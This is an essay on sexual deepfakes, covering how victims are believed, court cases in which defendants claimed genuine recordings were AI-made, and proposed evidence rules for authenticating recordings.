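In November 2024, Eaton and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one nude image each, of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, and told them it was entirely AI-generated. They asked participants to imagine that somebody had copied a clothed photograph from the person's social media page, used an app to "undress" it and shared the result. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5, including one that blamed the person for posing for the original photograph. The table gives the average ratings for making the image.

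| Participants from | Blame on the person pictured | Responsibility of the maker | Harm to the person pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.58 | 4.16 | 3.96 |
| Britain | 2.26 | 4.41 | 4.17 |
| Australia | 2.32 | 4.45 | 4.19 |

Participants in all three countries held the maker mainly responsible. Americans were a little harder on victims, but nationality accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in these answers. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, participants did not blame women more than men or Black victims more than others.

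Judgements of harm did differ. Participants thought women suffered slightly more than men (4.17 against 4.04). American participants thought making the image harmed a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). British and Australian participants did not show this pattern, and the American gap was not reliable for the harm of sharing the image. Eaton and colleagues suggest that some participants may have guessed the study was about race and adjusted their answers, in which case the real differences could be larger.

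Every participant knew the image was fake, so these results don't show whether they would have believed a victim who had to tell them so. The results do suggest that the head might accept that the picture of Leila is fake and still feel that a teacher should not put holiday photographs online.

Judgements of harm can decide a case even when nobody doubts the report. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) covers a lawsuit by two young women who say their school district mishandled their reports. They allege that the principal told a girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". If that is true, the principal may well have believed her but cared more about what would happen to the boys.

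*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), a much larger survey of 7,231 people in the same three countries, also found strong condemnation. Respondents thought it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and less bad to make an image for private use than to distribute one. They also had little familiarity with the technology, and many people may have heard of deepfakes without knowing how little work they take. This may matter more to Leila than their disapproval, because a head who doesn't know that an app can make such an image from one photograph has less reason to accept her explanation.

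A face-swapped image also victimizes the person whose body it uses, who is often a sex worker. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* describes an experiment in which 321 participants read short accounts of such cases. They blamed the victim more, and expected her to suffer less, when the image used her body rather than her face, especially if the account called her a sex worker. They considered the act equally criminal in both cases.

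Unlike Leila, she has to prove that part of the image is genuine and shows her, even though the face is another woman's. She may own the original footage, which would give her better evidence than Leila has. But she first has to come across the image, and no one who recognises the face will think to tell her.

### An image that nobody could find

Nadia has no picture to show anyone, and neither did several girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, on 26 August 2025. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025), an Associated Press article, describes that day, drawing in part on a recording of a disciplinary hearing.

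A 13-year-old and two friends told their guidance counsellor about rumours that nude images of students were circulating. According to the initial police report, quoted in WBRZ's *Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office shares update on investigation into AI nude images* (2025), the girls described a TikTok video with "their faces on nude bodies". They had not seen the images but had heard about them from boys, and they named a classmate and two students from other schools. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, and no student admitted to anything. Boys had been sharing the images on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them.

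The principal came to doubt that the images existed. At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone and why the school had let him ride the same bus as the girl. "Kids lie a lot," the principal answered, adding that there were no pictures when she checked again at two o'clock. About 15 minutes later, the girl got on the bus and saw the boy showing the images to a friend. She slapped him twice, two classmates joined in, and she then punched and stamped on him.

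A disciplinary panel expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks away from school. Her father said she skipped meals, couldn't concentrate and needed therapy for depression and anxiety. In November the school board let her return on probation. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reported that the expulsion stayed on her record.

The fight led investigators to the images. A student's video of it caused an outcry on Facebook, much of it against the students who had hit the boy. In response, officers took statements and obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts, according to *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (2025), a joint statement by the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office and the school district. They found AI-made nude images of eight girls at the school and two adults. Detectives charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-made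 images on 15 September, the date given in the sheriff's office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). The girl's hearing was the same day. Detectives charged a second boy in December and did not charge the girl.

The district denies that it ignored the girls. According to CBS News, it says administrators and the deputy began investigating at once. The joint statement says they interviewed several students, contacted parents, had found no evidence of any image by the end of the school day, and planned to resume the next morning. This defence has some force, because the girls' reports were second-hand and the school also owed the accused boy fair treatment.

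Still, failing to find a picture on an app that deletes pictures is only weak evidence that it never existed. Suppose a day's search would miss real Snapchat images 80 percent of the time. Someone who thought the girls' story 50 percent likely before a failed search should still think it 44 percent likely afterwards. If the images were supposed to be on a public website, where a search would miss them only 10 percent of the time, a failed search should lower the estimate to 9 percent. Likewise, an officer who asks Nadia for the picture should consider how likely she would be to have it if her story were true. She probably wouldn't have a copy of a picture sent in a chat that erases itself after a day.

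The principal's remark about lying also applies to the boys, who were children too, and whoever made the images had an obvious reason not to admit it. If she discounted the girls' account because of their age but gave weight to the boys' silence, the girls suffered a credibility deficit. Fricker might call this testimonial injustice if it came from prejudice about children rather than a hurried judgement on a confusing day.

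Nothing in these accounts suggests that the principal was more sceptical because she knew about deepfakes. She explained her doubts with a belief about children that long predates AI. Recent surveys might have made her less sceptical. Flynn and colleagues cite one in which 6 percent of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and another in which 36 percent of those aged 13 to 17 said somebody had used AI to make sexual images of them. These figures are so far apart that the true rate is uncertain, but even the lower one makes the girls' report unsurprising.

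When the image is gone, the best remaining evidence may be someone who saw it. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) studied 134 Reddit posts about specific cases. Bystanders wrote 45.5 percent of them, more than either victims or perpetrators. Perpetrators often targeted people they knew, so a bystander may know both sides, as Nadia's friend does. But people who post on Reddit may be unusually willing to talk, and telling strangers anonymously is much easier than giving the police a friend's name. Some replies were supportive, while others played down the harm.

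### Victims who did the investigating

Victims may have to find out who made an image even when they have a copy of it and the police believe them. In South Korea, women connected with Seoul National University received sexual deepfakes of themselves through Telegram, a messaging service that investigators find hard to penetrate. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed* reports that when one victim went to the police, an officer told her to write a complaint and warned that the police could do nothing immediately. Six months later, the police told her they were suspending the investigation because they could not identify a suspect. Another victim got the same answer.

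The victims began searching for the perpetrator themselves. According to CNN (2025), they got help from Won Eun-ji, an activist who had exposed a large sex-crime group on Telegram in 2020. She posed as a man in his thirties, entered the chat room where the images had circulated and spent nearly two years gathering information before helping the police set up a sting. The main perpetrator went on trial more than two and a half years after the first confirmed abuse and received a nine-year prison sentence. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reports that one victim told the Associated Press the abuse disrupted her doctoral studies for a year, and that doctors diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

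Other victims have investigated their own cases. Teachers in Incheon found the police lukewarm and identified a student by studying the classroom background and camera angle of a photograph, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Reluctant... Teacher Victim of Deepfake Catches Perpetrator Themselves*. An Inha University graduate entered the chat room where her images were posted and collected evidence for the police. Asia Business Daily's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate* reports that a man who had downloaded and distributed her images received a one-year prison sentence, but that the police had yet to identify the people running the room.

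In Australia, Hannah Grundy and her partner spent more than A$20,000 to protect themselves and stop the man responsible for deepfakes of her, according to the BBC's *Woman's deepfake betrayal by close friend*. When they heard the police had suspended the investigation, they paid for a detailed forensic report and threatened to complain to the police watchdog. A new detective took over, and within two weeks officers raided the home of a close friend, who admitted everything.

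Disbelief does not seem to have been the obstacle in these cases. The Korean police cited the difficulty of tracing people on Telegram, a real problem even if they fully believed the victims. But the result for victims was similar to being disbelieved, because nothing happened until they produced more evidence. To do that, Grundy needed money, and the Korean students needed an activist willing to spend two years under cover. Reporters tend to write about victims who succeed, so these stories don't show how many others gave up after the police wrote to say they had suspended the case.

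### How knowing about fakes can help

The public awareness that weakens Tomas's clip should also make Leila's denial easier to believe. Suppose the head thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she ever posed for such a picture. If an image like this is 50 times as likely to turn up when a teacher has posed for one as when she hasn't, seeing it should raise his estimate to 72 percent. If cheap apps have cut that ratio to 2, it should rise only to about 10 percent. He would then have little reason to call her in and ask why she posed, and anyone who says the picture is genuine would bear the burden of proof.

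The benefit is smaller for a woman the head already distrusts. If he starts at 30 percent, perhaps because he disapproves of how she dresses, the image brings him to 46 percent even at the lower ratio. As with genuine recordings, people whom listeners already tended to doubt remain worst off.

This benefit has some experimental support, though none of it involves sexual images. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a general warning helped the man in the fake confession but did not clear him.

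Real cases only hint at whether familiarity with AI fakes helps victims be believed. Strangers who had seen the Inha graduate's images wrote to ask, "is that really you?", which at least gave her a chance to say no. In Louisiana, the school doubted that the images existed, but no account describes an adult accusing the girls of posing for them, and the officials' statement refers to "artificially made" images. A generation earlier, girls who said that somebody had put their faces on nude bodies might have had to explain how that was possible. Taylor's manager, however, mistook a fake page for a real one, although Taylor could at least tell him that it was fake and expect him to know what she meant.

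The Louisiana girl was believed, but other students still ridiculed her. She said at her hearing that they had made fun of her body all day, and it probably made little difference to them whether the body was hers. People who know an image is fake won't accuse the victim of posing for it, but some will still enjoy it.

People whose genuine intimate pictures leak can also use public awareness of fakes by saying that the pictures are AI-made. This works like the liar's dividend, except that the victim is the one lying, to hide something others had no right to see. To prove that the picture is genuine, a former partner may have to admit that he had it and shared it.

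Nobody seems to have measured how often victims falsely claim that a genuine video is a deepfake, or how well the claim works. The closest evidence comes from experiments on politicians who made such claims. Grohmann and colleagues found that a false deepfake claim made viewers more inclined to doubt a genuine video, while Schiff and colleagues found that these claims usually won no extra support once people had seen the video. A woman trying to keep her job may only need to create doubt, so the first result is more encouraging for her.

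The lie could also harm her later. If she tells her employer that a picture is fake and then reports the leak to the police, saying the picture is real, the man who shared it can point out that she has changed her story. Some of the British officers in the 2005 study labelled rape reports false because complainants had given inconsistent statements, and such an officer might not ask why a woman had first called the picture fake.

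## What happens when an accused person says a genuine recording is AI-made?

Lawyers call it the deepfake defence when an accused person says that a recording is, or could be, AI-made. In the American cases that lawyers and journalists have written about, this defence has mostly failed to keep recordings out of evidence. The most important exception is a 2026 ruling by New York's highest court, which rejected videos that appeared to show a man sexually abusing a 14-year-old girl.

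### Admission and weight

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether to admit a recording as evidence, and the jury then decides how much weight, if any, to give it. As part of the decision to admit it, the judge considers whether there is enough reason to think the recording is what the side presenting it says it is. This step is called authentication.

The threshold for authenticating a recording in court is low. Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. The judge only has to be convinced that a reasonable juror could find a video genuine. The lawyers Ferraro and Gurney (2022) explain in *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?* that the party can call a witness who knows the item, or point to its distinctive features and the circumstances around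 it. States have their own versions of the rule. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) wrote that "the foundational bar is low", and Hruska's (2026) law review article on Iowa's rule calls the burden "not high".

Suppose the evidence would leave a fair-minded juror about 70 percent sure that a video is genuine. The judge should admit it, because a juror could reasonably find that it is more likely genuine than not. But if the video is the only evidence of the crime, the same juror should acquit, since 70 percent is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A deepfake defence can therefore lead to an acquittal even when it fails to keep the video out of evidence. In a civil suit, 70 percent would be enough for the complainant to win.

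If the foreman goes on trial, Tomas can testify that he left the phone on the shelf and that the clip shows what happened. That testimony should easily get the clip admitted. The foreman's lawyer can then ask Tomas in front of the jury which apps he has on his phone.

Riana Pfefferkorn, cited by Ferraro and Gurney, warns of a "reverse CSI effect", named after the television drama that supposedly taught jurors to expect forensic science in every case. Jurors may give a video little weight unless the party offering it shows that it came from a secure recording tool or pays for tests to rule out a deepfake. This is a prediction, and the mock jurors in the Swansea exercise seemed content with experts who vouched for a video.

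### A video sent to the woman in it

*State v. Amyda* is a clear ruling on a deepfake defence in an abuse case. As Brown describes it, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and identified the man from a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. Prosecutors charged Max Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

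Before trial, Amyda tried to keep the video out. He argued that prosecutors could not authenticate it, since they had no eyewitness to the abuse and nobody who knew how the file came to exist. His second argument relied on the best-evidence rule, which limits the use of copies. The video was a copy, he said, and its authenticity was doubtful because AI can now produce convincing fabrications. The trial judge rejected both arguments, and a jury convicted him.

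Iowa's Supreme Court affirmed the conviction on 9 October 2026, unanimously according to the law firm Nyemaster Goode. The judges held that the woman's detailed testimony about the room, her body, her clothing and the hand was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what prosecutors said. The video was a copy, which Iowa accepts unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. Amyda's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The judges acknowledged that AI fabrications are a growing danger but said speculation did not raise a genuine question. A tattoo that didn't match his, or an odd break in the picture, might have raised one.

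The ruling built on a decision from a year earlier. Laird (2025), in *A video of a video could be used as evidence in criminal trial*, reports that the same court let prosecutors in an assault case use a police officer's body-camera recording of a shop's security footage, because the shop had supplied the wrong time stamp for the original. The victim vouched for the footage, although he had blacked out.

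The woman in *Amyda* had slept through the abuse, so she also could not say from memory that it had happened. She could only confirm the details around it, which a forger with photographs of her bedroom and of Amyda's hand could in principle have copied. The video therefore depended partly on her word, as Rini feared recordings would. It was still stronger evidence than her word, because without it she could have told the police very little.

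Even if the trial judge had privately doubted her, he should have admitted the video, because the question was whether a reasonable juror could believe her. This low threshold protects a complainant from a sceptical judge, but jurors could still have decided that she had made the video or misidentified the hand. They could presumably also have compared the tattoo with the defendant's. Most complainants have much less evidence than that.

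Investigators had no device and no digital history, so they had little to go on except her account. A detective who suspected her of making the video could have closed the file before any judge considered whether the video was authentic.

### The same tactic in other cases

Few of the other well-known deepfake defences involve abuse. The table draws on Ferraro and Gurney and on a survey by Mitchell, a law student, who found very few affected cases and "staggeringly inconsistent results".

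| Case | What the defence questioned | Who had to produce evidence | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *US v. Doolin* | Online videos of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | Prosecutors, who compared the videos with police footage | The judge had not ruled by December 2022 |
| *US v. Reffitt* | Video from the defendant's own helmet camera, and other digital exhibits | Prosecutors, but the judge asked for no extra proof | No, the jury convicted him on all five counts |
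| *Huang v. Tesla* | Recorded statements by Elon Musk about Tesla's Autopilot | Musk, by testifying under oath | No |
| *US v. Khalilian* | A voice recording of threats | Prosecutors, through a witness who knew the voice | Probably not, from the judge's remarks |
| *Wisconsin v. Rittenhouse* | Whether an iPad's zoom altered footage of a shooting | Prosecutors, who had 15 minutes to find an expert | Yes, they could not zoom in |

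Doolin accepted that the threshold for authentication was low but argued that videos from the internet, with no record of who had handled them, should not meet it. Prosecutors replied that the footage matched surveillance and body-camera recordings at several distinctive points, and that his doubts affected how much weight the videos deserved, not whether they could be admitted. Tomas could not answer this way because he had only one clip from one phone.

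In *Reffitt*, the video was already in evidence when the defence lawyer asked an FBI agent whether she had heard of deepfakes. When prosecutors objected, the judge asked for a good-faith basis for the question, and let the lawyer continue after he said he wanted to know whether anyone had altered the exhibits. The agent said she had no reason to think the images were deepfakes, but that she checked "for things that are there, not for things that are not there". The jury also saw messages that Reffitt had sent his family, and in the video he could be heard declaring that he would take the Capitol. In a case that rested on a single video, an answer like hers could have seriously damaged the prosecution, and a defence lawyer could get it without offering any evidence of forgery.

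At Kyle Rittenhouse's trial, his lawyers said that enlarging footage on a tablet used AI to fill in detail, and the judge made the prosecutors prove that it did not. Nobody called the footage itself a deepfake. The prosecutors could not find an expert during a short break, so they lost the use of an exhibit that was already admitted and showed the jury the original clips on a large television instead. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, though it is impossible to know whether a closer view would have changed the verdict. A complainant whose lawyer enlarges or brightens a dark phone clip could face the same objection.

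The *Khalilian* judge may have asked for too little proof. When prosecutors proposed having someone familiar with the defendant's voice identify it, he replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." Mitchell objects that AI can now imitate a voice well, so a listener who recognises it has shown only that the recording sounds like the defendant. This matters for innocent defendants too, because a fake could pass the same test.

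### Asking the person in the recording

*Huang v. Tesla*, a suit over a death, offers a simple way to deal with a vague denial, which is to question the person recorded. The family's lawyers wanted Tesla to admit that recordings of Musk praising Autopilot were authentic. Tesla refused, saying that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes, but did not claim that these recordings were fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker thought this would let any famous person "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake". According to The Star's *Elon, or deepfake?* (2023), she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, including whether he had made the statements. Michigan Public (2023) reported that she was ordering him to testify under oath.

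If Tomas sued the foreman for damages, Tomas's lawyer could similarly ask the foreman under oath whether he hit the boy. Replying "Any teenager could make that" would not answer the question. A guilty foreman would have to admit the beating, lie under oath or refuse to answer, and in a civil case a judge may count a refusal against him. In a criminal trial he can stay silent while his lawyer suggests that the recording is AI-made.

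A baseless denial can also carry risks in court, because professional rules forbid lawyers from making frivolous arguments and judges may hold the denial against the party. In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defendants wanted the plaintiff's law firm removed from the case because of statements caught on video. The plaintiff's side offered an expert report saying the videos were deepfakes. The judge sided with the defendants and said the allegation made it look as if the firm was protecting its own interests. The foreman doesn't face these risks when he makes the same claim to the company's owner.

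### Videos that New York rejected

Eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled the other way by four votes to three. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026), writing for the majority, held that a family court should not have admitted three videos that appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's daughter, M.S. Erie County had accused the mother of failing to protect her children, and the videos were its only evidence of abuse. Without them, the Court of Appeals dismissed the county's petitions.

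A man under investigation for trading child abuse images told an FBI agent that he had hacked into home security cameras and saved the videos from one of them in 2019. The FBI found them on his computer about two and a half years later. M.S.'s mother identified her and D.K., the man in the videos, in still images, and a state investigator found that the mother's living room matched the one in the videos. M.S., by then 17, told an interviewer that nobody had touched her. The family court judge watched the interview and thought she was too frightened to speak honestly, because she had cried throughout and whispered one-word answers.

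M.S., her mother, D.K. and the hacker did not testify, so nobody who appeared in the videos vouched for them. The Iowa woman did vouch for hers.

Wilson relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case in which the same court found too little foundation for a grocery store's security tape of a robbery. The store owner had given the tape directly to the police two weeks after the crime, and an officer had confirmed the store's layout. Under *Patterson*, a video needs testimony from a witness to the events, testimony from someone who ran or maintained the camera, or other testimony that it truly shows what was in front of the camera. In the M.S. case, the FBI agent said, when asked, that he had not noticed anything that suggested tampering, but no one asked whether he had looked for it or knew how to.

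Wilson added that deepfakes make matching a room or a sofa less useful, since most fabricated videos start from real footage of real places and people. He called the likelihood of alteration "beside the point", because the county had not met its burden of establishing that the videos were reliable.

He was right about the sofa, since a hacker with many days of footage would have had the room and the faces. But Judge Madeline Singas, who dissented, listed details that are much harder to explain away. In D.K.'s bedroom, which had a fingerprint lock and no camera, police found objects that appear in the videos. In one video, the girl rubs her arm and D.K. asks whether that is where she "got her shot". The date stamp is from shortly after she received two vaccinations at a doctor's office. A forger would have needed to know or guess all this and imitate both their voices. These details are far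 more probable if the videos are genuine, so they should have made any listener much more confident that they were.

Singas also argued that nobody could have made such videos in 2019 or by 2022. Wilson replied that deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017. Singas has the stronger argument here, because those tools mostly put a new face on existing footage, while a forgery would have required several invented scenes with matching sound.

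The case is an odd example of a deepfake defence, because nobody used the word "deepfake" at trial. D.K.'s lawyer objected that the county could not show the videos were unaltered, and the mother's lawyer suggested that they might be "heavily altered". Judge Shirley Troutman, also dissenting, wrote that the mother first suggested on appeal that somebody had fabricated the abuse. The county lost partly because it had not answered that allegation, which nobody made while the county could still call witnesses.

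The county could still have prepared a better case. Police had seized D.K.'s computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them. The record showed no attempt to get a statement from the hacker, who had talked to the FBI voluntarily. Wilson said a few more questions to the agent might have been enough.

The judges disagreed most sharply about future cases. Wilson wrote that child victims would not have to testify. Singas thought that in practice they would, because an abuser or hacker who vouches for a video is confessing to a crime. Troutman doubted that local agencies could pay for experts, and cited a 2020 article in which Pfefferkorn wrote that probably "only a handful" of people were qualified to assess an alleged deepfake. There are surely more now, but a county that brings many such cases would still have to find and pay them.

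By the time of the ruling, M.S. was an adult and her 16-year-old brother was still in foster care. The family court had the videos destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked permission to appeal, so no expert can now examine them.

In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, counted 12 judges who had considered the videos at the three levels of court. Seven would have admitted them, but four of the five who would not were on the highest court, so their view prevailed. Weber (2026), in *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence in the Age of "Deepfakes"*, thought the ruling had probably made it harder to get video admitted at trial. Another law firm, Pryor Cashman, presented the ruling as useful to lawyers challenging video in a note titled *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission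 of Video Evidence*.

A New York court might well exclude the video of a woman who had the same evidence as the Iowa woman. She would have slept through the events, nobody who ran the camera would testify for her, and much of her evidence would consist of matching details. Under Wilson, circumstantial evidence can still be relevant, so a judge could distinguish her case, but her lawyer could not count on that.

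Most of the courts Singas cited are closer to Iowa's position. In a 2024 case that discussed deepfakes, Maryland's highest court said that a proponent "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity". Singas also pointed to a draft federal rule that would require a challenger to produce evidence of fabrication before the proponent had to answer.

Some federal judges want more caution. In July 2026 the Eighth Circuit declined to reconsider *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, in which prosecutors had used home security footage that had gaps of up to 22 minutes and did not show the car running the victim over. A dissenting judge said that nobody had explained the gaps or the camera, and that rapid advances in AI-made video were a reason for courts to be "more stringent". The gaps would have been a fair reason to doubt this particular recording even before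 AI, whereas the fact that software can make videos applies to any recording.

### When suspicion was right, and when it misfired

Courts do receive fakes, such as the fabricated video testimony a party submitted in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case from September 2025. The dissenting judge in *Belt* thought *Mendones* was one of the first times a trial court had faced deepfake video evidence. The video purported to show a witness speaking, so it gives little idea of how often people forge recordings of abuse.

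A low threshold for authentication lets some fakes into evidence, which endangers innocent people. Hruska discusses faked text messages, including ones an alleged victim could make, and a text message is much easier to forge than a video. If Tomas's foreman were innocent and the clip came from an AI app, he would need the judge and jury to take "that's AI" seriously, and he would need time and money to have someone examine the file.

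People can also be wrongly suspected of faking a genuine recording. In March 2021 a district attorney in Pennsylvania charged Raffaela Spone with harassment and said publicly that she had circulated deepfakes showing girls on her daughter's cheerleading team undressed, drinking and vaping. Two months later police dropped the deepfake allegation for lack of evidence. Ferraro and Gurney write that the videos appear to have been genuine, and that the girls and their parents had called them deepfakes to avoid embarrassment.

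In this case the claim that the videos were AI-made came from the people who reported them, and the authorities repeated it in public before they could support it. As a result, Spone was accused of forging videos that nobody had shown to be forged. The mistake could also hurt Leila, because a head teacher who remembers the case may wonder whether she too is hiding something real. The girls had an understandable reason to lie, but examining the files before holding a press conference would have been fairer to everybody involved.

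### Cases that leave no record

Published cases underrepresent successful uses of the deepfake defence because, in the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal but prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. *Amyda* produced a written opinion because the jury rejected the defence. If jurors had decided that the video might be AI-made, the case would have ended in an acquittal with no explanation. Appeal rulings are therefore a reasonable guide to what evidence judges will admit, but they are a poor guide to what juries believe.

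The effect of such a claim is harder to trace in protective-order hearings. Suppose Nadia asks for an order against her former boyfriend and plays a voicemail in which he threatens her, and he says an app made it. There is no jury, so the same judge decides whether to admit the voicemail and how much weight to give it. The judge can admit it, give it no weight without saying so, and rule that she has not proved her case. If the denial leaves the judge undecided, Nadia loses. Like most people in these hearings, she probably has no lawyer, so she is unlikely to appeal, and the order denying her request may not mention AI.

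There is a little more evidence from family courts, but it is mixed. In *Matter of M.S.*, judges threw out videos that were probably genuine, while in the British custody case described by Diamantis and colleagues, a mother used fake audio against her former husband. Judges in these disputes have to worry about both forgery by either parent and false claims of forgery, and two cases from two countries can't show which is more common.

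Cases that end before trial may be the largest hidden group. Suppose a prosecutor has a video but not the phone or the original file, and the complainant had been drinking. The prosecutor may expect the defence to suggest that the video is a deepfake, and may decide that a jury would not convict. The recorded reason will probably be insufficient evidence. That could reflect fear of the deepfake defence, an old distrust of complainants who drink or a sensible view of a weak case, and the complainant may never learn which. Employers and schools usually publish even less about their decisions.

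Few documented examples come from these settings, but that is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Even if half of the judges in protective-order hearings had started to discount voicemails, the law reports would show little sign of it. Measuring how often this happens would require observers to sit in on hearings and note each time someone calls a recording fake, what the judge asks for next, and who wins.

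## How should courts divide the burden of proving that a recording is real or fake?

The draft federal rule that American rulemakers are considering would first help victims by requiring the accused to produce evidence that a particular recording is fake before the complainant has to do more than vouch for it. The second step is harder on victims, because a complainant whose recording came under real suspicion could no longer count on her own testimony to get it admitted. No version of the rule settles who pays for the extra proof, which may matter more to a victim without money than who formally bears the burden.

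Suppose Tomas sues the foreman and has a genuine clip but can't afford an expert. The proposals differ in how much they would require of him and in how well they would protect an innocent foreman from a clip made with an AI app. That protection is the main reason for changing the rules.

### A rule in two steps

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher, proposed an early version of the rule, which NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes in part. If the challenger persuades the judge that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the evidence, the side offering it must show that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenger. Probative value is how much an item helps to prove something. The test is awkward for a video of a beating, because a genuine one is both highly probative and very damaging to the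 challenger, while a fake that the jury recognizes is neither.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to the federal rules, has kept the first step and replaced the second. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the working text of a new Rule 901(c). A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item "must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the party does so, the side offering the item must show that it is "more likely than not authentic" before the judge may admit it. The challenger must normally give notice before trial.

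The first step would help Tomas. Under the committee's draft note, a broad claim of "deepfake" is not enough, so the foreman could not make Tomas offer more proof just by saying that any teenager could make the clip. Tomas's own testimony would still be enough to get it admitted. The rule might also have changed the result in *Matter of M.S.*, the New York case about the abuse videos, because nobody there had offered evidence of fabrication.

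A good example of such evidence comes from *Mendones*, the California case with the fabricated witness video. One video's file data listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account required features available only on an iPhone 15 or later. Other signs are much weaker. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. These include missing file data, the lack of an original file, gaps in the record of who held the recording, audio glitches, and whether the person offering it is known to use generative AI tools.

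Many genuine victims would match several items on that list. A woman who sent a clip to her sister and then deleted it has only a copy, and the messaging app probably stripped its data. Tomas may well have AI apps on his phone, like other boys his age. Suppose 90 percent of forged clips lack their original data and 60 percent of genuine ones do too. Missing data would then multiply the odds of forgery by only 1.5. A judge who thought there was a 5 percent chance that Tomas had forged the clip should raise that to about 7 percent. Three independent signs of the same strength would bring it to 15 percent, far too low for a reasonable person to call the clip fake. The list will do little harm if judges ask how often each sign appears in genuine recordings, but it will hurt victims badly if judges treat it as a checklist.

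The May draft and its note leave unclear whether an accused person's own sworn denial would be enough. The foreman could testify that he never touched Tomas, which would imply that the clip is fake. When judges ask only whether evidence is "sufficient to support a finding", they generally don't decide whether the witness is honest, so a guilty man willing to lie under oath might meet the first requirement with his denial alone. The committee could close this gap by requiring some evidence about the recording itself.

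### When the complainant's word is not enough

If the foreman met the initial burden, Tomas would have to persuade the judge that the clip is probably genuine. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. That reasoning fits someone identifying a voice on a recording of a call she was not part of better than it fits Tomas, who was there and can hardly be mistaken about whether the foreman beat him. He might be lying, but cross-examination exists to deal with that.

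Tomas's phone, the doctor's note and the workmate's account should together easily persuade a fair judge that the recording is more likely real than fake. The woman in *Amyda*, who had no device to offer, would have had more trouble if the defence had found anything odd in the file.

The higher standard also gives more power to a sceptical judge. Suppose reasonable people could disagree about whether a clip is genuine, and the judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that it is. Today she should admit it and let the jury decide. Under the second step she would have to exclude it, and if the complainant had little other evidence, the case would probably end there. The same change would help an innocent defendant, because a judge who suspects a forgery could keep it from a jury that might be fooled. Capra's April memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) makes this the main argument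 for the rule, because under the present standard even a well-supported challenge has little effect on whether the judge admits the item.

The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier propose a slightly different version in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They would require the same higher proof once a challenger identifies "a specific, articulable basis" for thinking that AI made or materially altered the item. Identifying a basis is easier than producing evidence, so Tomas would reach the expensive step more often.

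| Approach | What the accused must do first | What the victim must then do | Main risk for a victim without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present federal rule | Nothing | Offer enough for a reasonable juror to find the recording genuine, often her own testimony | The jury hears "it could be AI" and gives the recording little weight |
| New York's 2026 majority | Nothing | Find a witness to the events or the camera, or other proof that the video is true | She has no such witness |
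| Grimm and Grossman | Show that a jury could reasonably find AI fabrication or alteration | Show that the recording's value as proof outweighs the prejudice | The outcome is hard to predict |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication | Persuade the judge that the recording is probably genuine | Her own testimony may not be enough |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | Identify a specific reason for suspicion | Persuade the judge that the recording is probably genuine | A flaw common in genuine files may count as a reason |

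None of these approaches would burden Leila much if she sued her former colleague, because she would be offering the image as a fake. Brinsa reports that under Capra's latest draft, from September 2026, the new test does not apply to someone who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake.

### Where the federal rules stand

Rule 901(c) is a working draft that the committee has not approved. In May 2026 the committee decided that the courts did not yet need it, partly because few judges had encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had surveyed federal judges that January, and 931 (45 percent) replied. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and ten of those judges said it had happened only once. A majority of respondents still favoured a rule.

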